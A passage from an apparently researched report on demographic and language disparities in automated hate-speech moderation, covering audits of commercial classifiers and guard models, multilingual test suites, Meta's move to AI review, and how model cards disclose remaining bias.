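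Some of Perspective's misses on ToxiGen come from the threshold. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, but it flagged only a quarter of the hateful ones. It also flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have raised both rates.

Audit results depend just as much on the choice of dataset. Jigsaw published Civil Comments and built Perspective, whose documentation reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. A customer who relied on the documentation would expect far better results on unfamiliar text than the tool gave.

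Even the best result in the table would look worse on live traffic. The main tests on Civil Comments and ToxiGen used only texts on which all raters agreed, which removes the hardest cases, and the samples were balanced so that half the texts were hateful. More than nine in ten of Amazon's flags on Civil Comments were correct. With the same error rates on Bluesky, where 2.7% of posts were harmful, only about one flag in four would be correct.

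### Which groups the services got wrong

Hartmann and colleagues calculated an AUC for each group on a mixture of texts about the group and texts drawn from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all had their lowest AUCs on comments about LGBTQIA+ people (0.85, 0.72 and 0.86) and their second lowest on comments about Black people (0.86, 0.73 and 0.87). These figures don't support the paper's description of content about Black people as the second best handled, after content about women.

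The most extreme over-flagging came from Google. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. At most 200 of those were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 (92.5%) of the harmless sentences.

The swap test used 34 identity words, each matched with a word for a dominant group, in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts. LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Amazon penalised Muslim and Jewish terms most, but the effect disappeared in hateful sentences, where the rest of the text had already raised the score. OpenAI looked least biased overall.

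There are many real posts, but they support only narrow conclusions. HateXplain supplied 4,140 pairs with Muslim terms, but 97% were hateful, leaving about 120 harmless ones. It supplied 31 pairs for disability, and Hartmann and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

Under-protection followed a different pattern, with high miss rates for hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, while the paper's abstract singles out LGBTQIA+ people as targets of implied hate. In the swap test, Latino terms usually scored lower than "white man" and similar phrases. Hartmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data contained few attacks on Latino people, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the data. Some of their group samples were also small. Civil Comments supplied 130 comments about Latino people, half of them hateful, so a measured miss rate of 20% would have a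 margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Two audit methods also gave seemingly conflicting results for Google's service. Hartmann and colleagues expected the swap test to show a large penalty for Muslim terms, because the service had flagged so many harmless texts about Muslims, but it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" might be responsible, but "Islam" was one of the words they swapped. A simpler possibility is that the service gives higher scores to text about religion in general, since the words that contributed most to its false positives included "christians", "mormon" and "hindu". If "Muslim" and "Christian" both raise the score, swapping one for the other shows no difference, even though every harmless sentence about either religion is still at risk of being flagged.

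### What the mistakes looked like

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type, using each word's contribution to the classification as a guide. Neutral sentences that mention a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives for four of the services but only 6% for Perspective, whose developer, Jigsaw, had spent years working on this fault. Perspective's largest category was slurs and profanity in harmless contexts, at 23%. Posts in a dialect such as African-American English accounted for 1% to 7% of each service's false positives.

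Those percentages are each type of text's share of the errors, not the rate at which the tool misclassifies that type. A tool could misclassify every reclaimed slur and still make few such errors if the dataset contains few reclaimed slurs.

The researchers' reading also cast doubt on some of the labels. In about a quarter of the supposed misses, they either thought the text wasn't hateful or couldn't decide. In about a fifth of the false positives, they either thought it was hateful or couldn't decide. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6 after leaving out the undecided cases. The true error rates could therefore be noticeably lower than those in the first table. But bad labels would have to be very unevenly distributed to account for Google's result on Jewish people.

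### A second audit with the opposite ranking

Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai, another commercial service, in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*. They found that OpenAI was the least fair and Google the fairest, nearly the reverse of what Hartmann and colleagues found.

One audit used comments from Civil Comments that mention a single identity, grouped by gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. It also used 1,147 political comments from Reddit, which three graduate students labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. A comment counted as unsafe if a service gave it a score of at least 0.5 in any category, except for OpenAI, where the audit used the service's own verdict.

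The main measure was demographic parity, the difference between the share of comments about one group that a service flags and the share for another group. For OpenAI, the difference was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation (comments about heterosexual people compared with comments about other orientations), 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. A second measure made the same comparison among comments that another model had judged negative towards the group. All four services had their largest differences on sexual orientation.

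The two audits disagree mainly because they measure different things. Demographic parity takes no account of whether a flag was right. If a service has the same error rates for two groups, the difference in the shares it flags is

(share of harmful comments flagged − share of harmless comments flagged) × difference in base rates

A better classifier has a larger first factor, so the difference is larger. The table shows this difference for two invented groups, in which 10% and 25% of comments are harmful, using the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured on Civil Comments.

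| | Flagged, first group | Flagged, second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 62.4% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
| OpenAI | 22.8% | 31.4% | 8.6 points |
| Perfect classifier | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

This measure ranks Google as the fairest and a classifier that makes no mistakes as the least fair. It also gives an almost perfect score to Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which assigns labels by coin toss. They acknowledge that Google flagged many more comments than the others, perhaps because some of its 16 categories, such as health, politics, and religion and belief, have little to do with safety.

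A service that flags nearly everything treats all groups alike, and differences can appear once it becomes more selective. Achara and Chhabra's results support this explanation. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, Google became less fair, while Perspective became fairer.

Hartmann and colleagues' ranking is the better guide to which groups suffer errors, because they used labels and gave each group equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The two audits may also have tested different versions of OpenAI's tool, since Hartmann and colleagues' documentation lists text-moderation-001, while Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007. Both audits point to comments about gay people and other sexual minorities as being at greatest risk, although how much of the 13.2 points consists of mistakes can't be determined from the parity figure alone.

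Achara and Chhabra also looked at OpenAI's results on comments that mention two identities. When comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the difference by gender fell from 7.4 points to 3.5 and the difference by ethnicity rose from 5.1 to 10.4, which an audit of one attribute at a time would not have shown.

In a stability test, translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed about 5% of OpenAI's verdicts and 1% to 3% of Perspective's. Verdicts can change with wording unrelated to identity, so a single pair of sentences is weak evidence of bias.

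### What Twitter could see from the inside

Before these audits, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes had shown in *Fighting hate speech, silencing drag queens?* (2021) that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ speech and counter-speech, as Hartmann and colleagues recount. Drag queens use mock insults among themselves to show solidarity and to practice dealing with hostility, but these insults look like abuse when judged by the words alone.

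A year later, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter published *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), an audit that used access outsiders don't have. It examined a model that scored English tweets for borderline abuse. Twitter left high-scoring tweets online but stopped recommending them to people who didn't follow the author. An over-flagged user would have lost readers without losing any posts, and might never have noticed.

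The team drew its list of terms from the abuse model's errors instead of starting with a set of identity terms. They trained a simple model to predict, from the words in a tweet, whether the abuse model had wrongly flagged it, then read the 350 most predictive words out of 6,313. Many were familiar, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black". An outsider could easily have left out others, such as "Palestine", "Ethiopia", "privileged" and swear words that people use for emphasis. "Racist" also appeared, probably because people use it when they object to racism.

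Inside access also let the team identify a likely cause. To find enough abuse for training, Twitter had its raters label many tweets that the existing model scored as likely to be abusive. Harmless tweets containing a word like "queer" were therefore underrepresented in the training data. The team added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the affected words and retrained the model.

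| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in BPSN AUC between best and worst keyword | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| Spread of BPSN AUC across keywords, corrected for noise | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Gap in BNSP AUC between best and worst keyword | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| AUC, random English tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

Yee and colleagues conclude that the new model is better but call the improvement minimal. Even this may overstate the improvement. The gap between the best and worst keywords narrowed by a sixth, but such gaps are sensitive to chance, and some keywords had few test tweets ("privileged" had 79). The corrected spread hardly changed. Over-flagging decreased for some keywords and increased for others.

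Even with access to the model, the data and the traffic, the team could explain why the bias arose but not why the remedy worked for one word and failed for another. They checked the amount of data per keyword, the share of it that was abusive and how much they had added, but none of these explained the difference. They also treated the raters' labels as correct, though they suspected bias in those as well.

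### Language models as moderators

Newer language models, unlike older tools, can take a post's author into account if the platform gives them information about that person. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) tested how the models use this information.

Davidson gave AI models a hate-speech policy and used a conjoint experiment, a method from survey research, to compare their decisions with those of 1,854 people. A program generated simulated social-media posts that varied in several features, including whether they contained a slur and who appeared to have written them. Because the features varied independently, Davidson could estimate how much each one changed the chance that a post was judged to break the rules. The replication files cover GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and open-weight models, and include versions of the posts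 without a name or without a face.

The larger models' judgements depended on context much as people's did. An earlier paper on GPT-4o alone, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that the model recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. This improves on tools that score the words alone and addresses the failure described in the drag-queen study.

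But biases tied to demographics and to particular words remained widespread, and smaller models had more of both. This matters where a small model filters the posts that reach a larger one. Agreement with human raters is also a limited standard, since raters have their own biases. The simulated posts stated or showed the author's identity, which a platform usually has to guess.

A model that considers the author's race can also use it badly. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, gave four open-source models the same utterance with different speakers. The models were far more likely to call it "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. Both studies found that models respond to race, which helped them interpret a slur in one study but led them to penalise a speaker for identical words in the other. Operators can't simply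 turn this response off with instructions, which Davidson found could strengthen a model's sensitivity to context but not eliminate it.

Models also differ in which uses of a slur they treat as harmless. Fasching and Lelkes, at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, compared seven moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences. Some sentences put a slur in a positive statement, such as one calling the group great people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Either policy is defensible, since raters would probably disagree about such sentences too. But a gay user could write the same post on two sites and have it removed from only one because the sites chose different suppliers.

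The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports the concern that a few dominant models will impose one view of harm everywhere. For now, disagreement between suppliers looks like the more immediate problem.

Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) had language models moderate content while playing people with different political views. Larger models became more sensitive to hate against their persona's own side, whether left or right. Few platforms would assign such a persona on purpose, but the result shows that the wording of a prompt can move errors from one group to another without retraining.

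Dialect is a separate problem, because models can react to it even when nobody states the author's identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared how dialect and stated identity affect the safety behaviour of language models. The Chinese model Qwen served as a baseline, and its results suggest that dialect disparities come from particular training methods and are not inherent in language models. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the same architecture could have a large dialect gap or none. *Dialect vs Demographics* added dialect markers to its prompts artificially, so its results may not apply to native speakers' writing.

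*Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias* tested models on 109 templates of non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ slurs. Targeted tests like this can reveal failures that a general dataset would have too few relevant examples to measure.

### Which disparities remain

Nobody has run the same test on each generation of tools, so the evidence for progress comes from comparing different studies. Neutral mentions of identity caused a smaller share of the errors in Perspective than in its competitors, and larger language models can now use context to interpret reclaimed slurs. Implied hate has proved harder to handle, and only 30.4% of the 56 studies in the review that Vergani summarises fully addressed it. In the same review, studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report fairness tests. Smaller models still show demographic bias,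 and some tools still perform differently across dialects.

More frequent audits would help, since several of the models tested here are already out of date. One obstacle is the number of queries an audit needs. For some of the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, analysing individual words took two weeks of continuous requests. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) proposes choosing queries adaptively so that an audit of a closed language model needs fewer of them.

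The table lists the disparities that auditors have quantified. Their sizes are in different units, so they can't be ranked against each other. Dates for Hartmann and colleagues are test dates, and all others are publication dates.

| Group or dialect | Direction of error | Size | Tool | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the word "gay" | Over-flagging | Scores 0.24 higher on average than with the comparison word | Five commercial services | 2024 | Hartmann and colleagues |
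| Jewish people | Over-flagging | At least 92.5% of harmless sentences flagged, against 39.1% for the whole dataset | Google | 2024 | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Groups targeted by implied hate | Under-protection | 75.4% missed, against 20.9% of the abuse in Civil Comments | Perspective | 2024 | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Sexual minorities | Unclear, as the measure ignores whether flags are right | 13.2-point difference in the share of comments flagged | OpenAI | 2025 | Achara and Chhabra |
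| Identity terms and other keywords | Over-flagging | BPSN AUC 0.264 lower for the worst keyword than for the best, after mitigation | Twitter's abuse model | 2022 | Yee and colleagues |
| Chicano English | Over-flagging | 28 points more harmless prompts flagged than in Standard American English | NSFW-T | 2026 | Kim and colleagues |
| African-American English | Under-protection | 73.1% of harmful prompts missed, against 70.0% in Standard American English | OpenAI | 2026 | Kim and colleagues |

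## Gaps between languages, in tests and on platforms

Most of the audits in the last section tested English, the language with the most training data. Comparing languages is harder than comparing identity groups, because an auditor can't turn an English comment into an Arabic one by swapping a word. Machine translation doesn't solve this because, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, it tests the classifier on translated text, which differs from what people write. A fair comparison needs test cases that native speakers have written or checked.

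### Tests written by native speakers

HateCheck, the English suite from the last section, is a functional test. Each group of cases checks whether a classifier can handle one use of language. Many of the hateful and harmless cases share words. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain "queer", but only the second is an attack. A classifier that relies on that word alone will get one of them wrong.

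Röttger and colleagues used HateCheck to test two research models and two commercial services. According to Sabadin and colleagues, all four correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs and labelled the rest as hateful. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contain many examples of friendly swearing but few of people using a slur in solidarity.

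Multilingual HateCheck, published in 2022, added Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native-speaking experts wrote the test cases. Each language has the same kinds of case, but they aren't translations of one another, so the cases may be harder in some languages than in others. The Hindi cases use Latin letters, as many people do when they write Hindi informally online.

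### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on the two suites:

- A word list, which flags any text containing a word from HurtLex, a collection of offensive words in more than fifty languages that grew out of an Italian list.
- A multilingual toxicity classifier, which flags texts that score at least 0.5.
- Qwen3Guard 0.6B, a small guard model from 2025 with 0.6 billion parameters and a reported coverage of 119 languages.
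- Qwen3Guard 8B, a larger model from the same family.
- PolyGuard, a 2025 guard model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers trained it on 17 languages, including all eleven in the test.

The test used 882 to 973 harmless cases per language that resemble hate because they mention a group, quote hate to oppose it, negate a hateful statement or contain swearing. It also used 138 to 145 hateful cases per language that demean a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. For most languages, the guard models were run on only a sample of about 418 harmless cases.

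This comparison is deliberately hard because the harmless cases contain the words that a crude system flags and the hateful cases lack them. In English, the word list flagged 53% of the harmless cases and 39% of the hateful ones, which is worse than chance. It would do better on ordinary posts, where abuse often contains abusive words. The scores therefore measure how well a system separates hateful from harmless text when the vocabulary is misleading, not its error rate on live traffic.

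The team used the native speakers who had labelled the same cases when the suites were built as a baseline. It compared each speaker's balanced accuracy with each system's AUC, which here is the chance that a hateful case scores above a harmless one. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no decisions. The comparison slightly favours the systems, because AUC is based on their whole ranking, while the speakers had to give a yes-or-no answer.

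The systems scored reliably lower than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by 6 to 55 points. The table gives balanced accuracy for the word list and the native speakers, and AUC for the other systems.

| | Average of the nine other languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
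| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French. These are weak evidence in the models' favour, because the French annotators themselves labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful, which made the standard easy to reach. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, at 0.85 against 0.90 for the annotators. The standard is highest in English because its suite kept only cases on which most annotators agreed, but even without English, 46 of the remaining 50 combinations fall short.

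In nine languages, the two larger guard models closed more than half of the performance gap between the small model and native speakers. In Arabic and romanised Hindi they barely improved on the small model, although speakers of those languages had no particular difficulty with the cases.

The larger Qwen3Guard was arguably worse for Arabic speakers than the small one. It flagged fewer harmless cases (29% against 43%) but missed more of the implicit hate (63% against 50%). It was barely better at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones, so most of the change came from flagging fewer cases of both kinds.

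Sabadin and his co-authors conclude that the gap between languages grows with capability, but their evidence for this is limited to three guard models, only two of them from the same family. The gaps in protection themselves are well supported. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rate for implicit hate was 68.6 percentage points higher in romanised Hindi than in English, while noise alone would produce a best-to-worst gap of about 23.5 points.

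### How one threshold fails two languages

A classifier can rank posts equally well in two languages and still make opposite errors in them if the platform uses a single threshold. Suppose it gives harmless posts a score of 0.2 and hateful posts 0.4 in one language, but 0.6 and 0.8 in another. It ranks posts perfectly in both. With a single threshold of 0.5, the platform would leave up every hateful post in the first language and flag every harmless post in the second. A threshold of 0.3 for the first language and 0.7 for the second would fix both problems.

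The toxicity classifier in the eleven-language test had a large shift of this kind. A typical harmless case scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Each cell below shows the share of harmless cases flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed.

| | English | French | Portuguese | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 21.1% / 73.6% | 29.0% / 75.4% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
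| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 41.9% / 54.3% | 57.8% / 24.6% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 42.0% / 25.0% | 43.8% / 28.3% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 30.3% / 12.1% | 25.6% / 12.3% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 63.0% / 5.0% | 63.6% / 3.6% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

At the same threshold, the classifier over-flagged more in Portuguese and missed more than twice as much hate in French. Setting a separate threshold for each language would mostly have traded one kind of error for the other, because the classifier also ranked hateful and harmless cases poorly. A classifier that can't distinguish the two flags the same share of both, so its false positive rate and miss rate add up to 100%. For this classifier, they added up to 96% in French and 94% in English.

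Widening the word list's coverage has the same effect as lowering a threshold, in that the list misses fewer harmful cases but flags more harmless ones. HurtLex has many English entries, so it flags much harmless English. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the script of formal Hindi, so it matched nothing in the romanised cases. Across the eleven languages, the list's rates of misses and false flags had a correlation of −0.91. Adding words doesn't help much. When the team put very common words back into the list, misses in English fell to 45.7%, but the list flagged 70.2% of the harmless cases.

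Romanised Hindi also shows that a single error rate can mislead. All three guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless cases in it than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate in it. A platform that published only its wrongful flags would appear to treat these users best. The toxicity classifier missed 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi, and its AUC was higher there than in any other language, so a classifier can detect hate written in this script.

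Sabadin and colleagues also report that PolyGuard concentrates both failures on Arabic, but the evidence for this is mixed. Arabic had the highest false positive rate, but German's was only 3.6 points lower, and by the team's own test the differences in PolyGuard's over-flagging were no larger than chance would produce. Arabic's miss rate was the second highest, after Hindi's. There is stronger evidence that PolyGuard protects Arabic speakers less than speakers of the nine other languages.

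The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. This may explain some of the over-flagging, since such a model might reasonably err towards flagging any text that quotes hate. It explains the differences between languages less well, because the mismatch between the models' purpose and the test was the same in all eleven. No system in the test had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models handle Arabic or romanised Hindi.

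The authors favour judging messages by what they do rather than by their vocabulary, an approach their company, Tuteliq, develops. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the systems' outputs so others can check the scores. Their broader hypothesis is that systems built around behaviour would serve languages more evenly, which they acknowledge remains untested.

### Languages with less data

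None of the eleven languages is low-resource, a term for languages with little text and few labelled examples for training, so the gaps may be wider in languages that are. Sabadin and colleagues point to AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate-speech and abuse datasets in fifteen African languages. Native speakers who knew the regional culture labelled the texts, and the performance of the models tested depended heavily on the language. AfriHate also describes both failures in the Global South, where some abuse went unmoderated while keyword filters that ignored context removed harmless posts.

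SEAHateCheck, published in 2026, applies the HateCheck approach to languages of Southeast Asia. It found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, and persistent trouble with implicit hate. That matches the results of the eleven-language test, but the two used different cases and models, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Developers of guard models have extended them to other languages largely by machine-translating English safety data. This is much cheaper than hiring native speakers, and it probably works for threats that people phrase in similar ways everywhere. But a translated dataset won't contain an insult that exists only in Tagalog, or a harmless Tagalog expression that sounds like an insult. Another weak point is sentences that mix languages, which many people use. Test sets rarely include such sentences, so error rates on them are largely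 unknown.

Perspective's scores were uneven across languages too. A review of research on the tool by Hartmann and colleagues cites one study that found higher toxicity scores for German text than for comparable text in other languages. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have acted on the English insult and left the Hindi one up. One word is weak evidence about a whole language, but a site that used the same threshold for every language had no protection against such differences. Outsiders couldn't trace the differences to a cause because Jigsaw didn't disclose who had labelled the training data.

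Sites that now have to replace Perspective may lose coverage of some languages. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, supports seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

### Errors on Meta's platforms

Outsiders know much less about how these gaps affect people on real platforms. Some of the best-known evidence comes from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, recalled in July 2026 that, according to these documents, Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", while often failing to detect hate speech.

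That wording leaves unclear what the 77% is a share of. It most plausibly means that 77% of the Arabic posts deleted as terrorist content were harmless, which would put precision at 23%. Deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left little Arabic on Facebook. The figure is several years old and covers one policy area, but EFF says that researchers in the region still report excessive removals and that ways to get a post restored have nearly collapsed.

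EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, on one likely cause. Labelled datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained inconsistencies and errors, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages.

Moderation can make opposite errors in neighbouring languages. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, speakers described over-moderation of Arabic alongside under-moderation of hate speech in Hebrew, which they attributed to a lack of suitable classifiers. Under-moderation can have grave consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite an Amnesty International report that Meta's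 systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia. Classifiers were only part of both failures, but in both cases the systems worked poorly in the languages of the people at risk.

Meta's technology has changed since then. Its older systems covered about 80 languages. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer ones cover the languages of 98% of people online and can adapt to regional slang and code words. This could help people whose languages weren't covered before, since even a mediocre system may find threats that nobody was looking for. It may also remove harmless posts that software previously left alone. Covering a language also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as PolyGuard's results in Arabic and Hindi show.

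Meta is relying less on people to review content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of the company's content review. APC, a network of civil-society groups, argues in its essay *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the cuts to safety teams will affect users in the Global South most. The essay bases this argument on past failures and includes no measurements of the new systems.

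The *Guardian* published interviews with several unnamed Meta employees on 25 November 2026. Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that, according to these employees, the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Users then found it harder to get such mistakes corrected. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) adds one employee's point that software works faster than people, so it can make more mistakes before anyone notices.

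Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that, after an independent human-rights review, it introduced a system that sends posts in a particular Arabic dialect to the moderators most likely to understand it. Sending posts to these moderators addresses one cause of errors, provided Meta keeps enough of them.

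The employees and Meta could both be right. The employees see individual failures and may have no way of counting them. Meta does count them, but it hasn't published the underlying data or a breakdown by language.

### Who bears the remaining errors

The same average improvement can hide opposite results for a smaller language. In this invented example, a platform makes 900,000 moderation decisions in a majority language and 100,000 in a minority language. The table shows the number of mistakes.

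| | People | AI, first case | AI, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 45,000 | 36,000 | 40,500 |
| Minority language | 8,000 | 10,100 | 5,600 |
| Total | 53,000 | 46,100 | 46,100 |

In both cases the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall than people. Mistakes in the minority language rise by 26% in the first case but fall by 30% in the second, perhaps because the human reviewers there never knew the language well. If a platform reports only the total, its users can't tell which case they are in.

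The gains vary between types of content. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta reported that mistakes fell by more than 60%, compared with an average of 13%. The gains could vary just as much between languages.

Global precision figures can also obscure poor accuracy in a single language. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If 2% of Facebook's removals were in a language where only half were correct, and 91% of the others were correct, the overall figure would still be just above 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, but did not specify whose posts it affected.

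Precision also doesn't count the violating posts a system misses. A classifier that never flagged anything in Tigrinya, the language of most Tigrayans, would add no wrongful removals to the total. A platform needs to report both wrongful removals and missed violations for each language, and how human reviewers perform on the same posts.

Meta compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but it doesn't say whether a system must pass that comparison in every language in which it will be used. Testing every language this way would require experienced reviewers in each one, and a company loses such reviewers when it cuts review staff. EU law now requires the largest platforms to report error indicators for each of the EU's official languages, which don't include Arabic or Hindi.

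## What developers tell users about remaining bias

Few people who choose a moderation tool can audit it first, so a newspaper that screens reader comments or a volunteer who runs a forum depends mostly on what the developer has published. Many developers now publish a model card, a short document on the model's intended use, test results and known limits. In these documents, developers often admit that some bias remains, but they rarely include the error rates a user would need to tell how much.

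### What a model card should contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after several cases in which people discovered a system's biases only once it was in use. The card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

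Developers list the groups and conditions, called "factors", across which they expect performance to vary. They also list the factors they tested and explain any difference between the two lists. They then break down the results by each factor and by combinations of factors. For a classifier, they report the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the shares of positive and negative predictions that are wrong, along with confidence intervals and the decision threshold. A digital model card would ideally have a slider that shows how the results change with the threshold.

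Mitchell and colleagues ask for all the error rates because readers have different interests. In their example, the people running a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people being watched may want few false alarms.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" illustrates its format with two cards. One card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives four error rates by age and gender at a threshold of 0.5. It shows that many of the older men the model labels as smiling are not smiling.

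The other card, for Perspective's toxicity model, compares the first version with the fifth and shows that the first did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". It also warns that the tool is not for fully automated moderation and that the artificial test sentences cover only a narrow set of comments.

By the proposal's own standards, the toxicity classifier's card is worse than the smile detector's. Its only measure is "pinned AUC", which is how well the model ranks toxic sentences above harmless ones in a mix of sentences about one group and sentences about others. A moderator can't tell from this score whether the model flags too many harmless comments about a group or misses too many toxic ones, or how many harmless comments about lesbians it would flag at a threshold of 0.7.

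Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that no format can prevent misleading results. They hoped that letting users compare models would give developers an incentive to write good cards. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. That gives developers some reason to write a card, but not necessarily to include unflattering results for particular groups.

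### Six tools compared

The table below compares the documents for six tools. The Perspective entries draw on the 2018 card, research on the tool, and Jigsaw's later documentation as reproduced in ModsysML's *Google*. The Detoxify entries come from Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the card for one of its models. OpenAI describes its moderation endpoint in *omni moderation information for developers* and its policy-reading model in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The Llama Guard entries come from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and the ShieldGemma entries come from Google's *ShieldGemma* card and the technical report *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

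| Tool | Error rates by group | Results by language | Who labelled the data | Threshold advice | Named failures | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Ranking scores for identity terms | Published in a research paper | 3 to 10 crowd workers per comment | Depends on the number of moderators | High scores for words such as "gay" and "Muslim" | Unannounced retraining |
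| Detoxify | One score combining nine groups | One score for seven languages | Up to 10 people per comment | None | Treats swearing as toxic whatever the intent | Two copies that give different results |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | One figure for all hateful content | Ten languages, compared with the old model's English | Some examples are synthetic | Start with the model's own verdict | Bias reduced "to some degree" | A dated version, and a "latest" version that changes |
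| gpt-oss-safeguard | None for moderation | None for moderation | Not stated | None | Can invent parts of its reasoning | Downloadable, so a copy stays fixed |
| Llama Guard 4 | None | English, and an average of seven others | Not stated | None | Topics that need current facts; manipulation by users | Compared with version 3; downloadable |
| ShieldGemma | None | English only | Three raters, by majority vote | Adjust to the use | Verdicts may change when groups are swapped | Downloadable, so a copy stays fixed |

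The documents for Detoxify and the last three tools contain no false positive rate or miss rate for any identity group. Some include fairness results, but these measure something else or leave out the numbers.

Google writes that its evaluation of ShieldGemma "focused primarily on fairness characteristics" and that the models "met internal guidelines". It publishes neither the guidelines nor the results.

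The technical report is more informative. Zeng and colleagues had a language model find identity terms in the training examples and swap in others from the same category, such as one ethnicity for another. People then removed the bad examples, and the rest kept their original labels. The researchers warn that the classifier may still label a text differently when the group it mentions is swapped, which they attribute mostly to biases in the data used to train the underlying language model. They don't say how often this happens, so readers can't tell whether it affects one swap in a thousand or one in ten.

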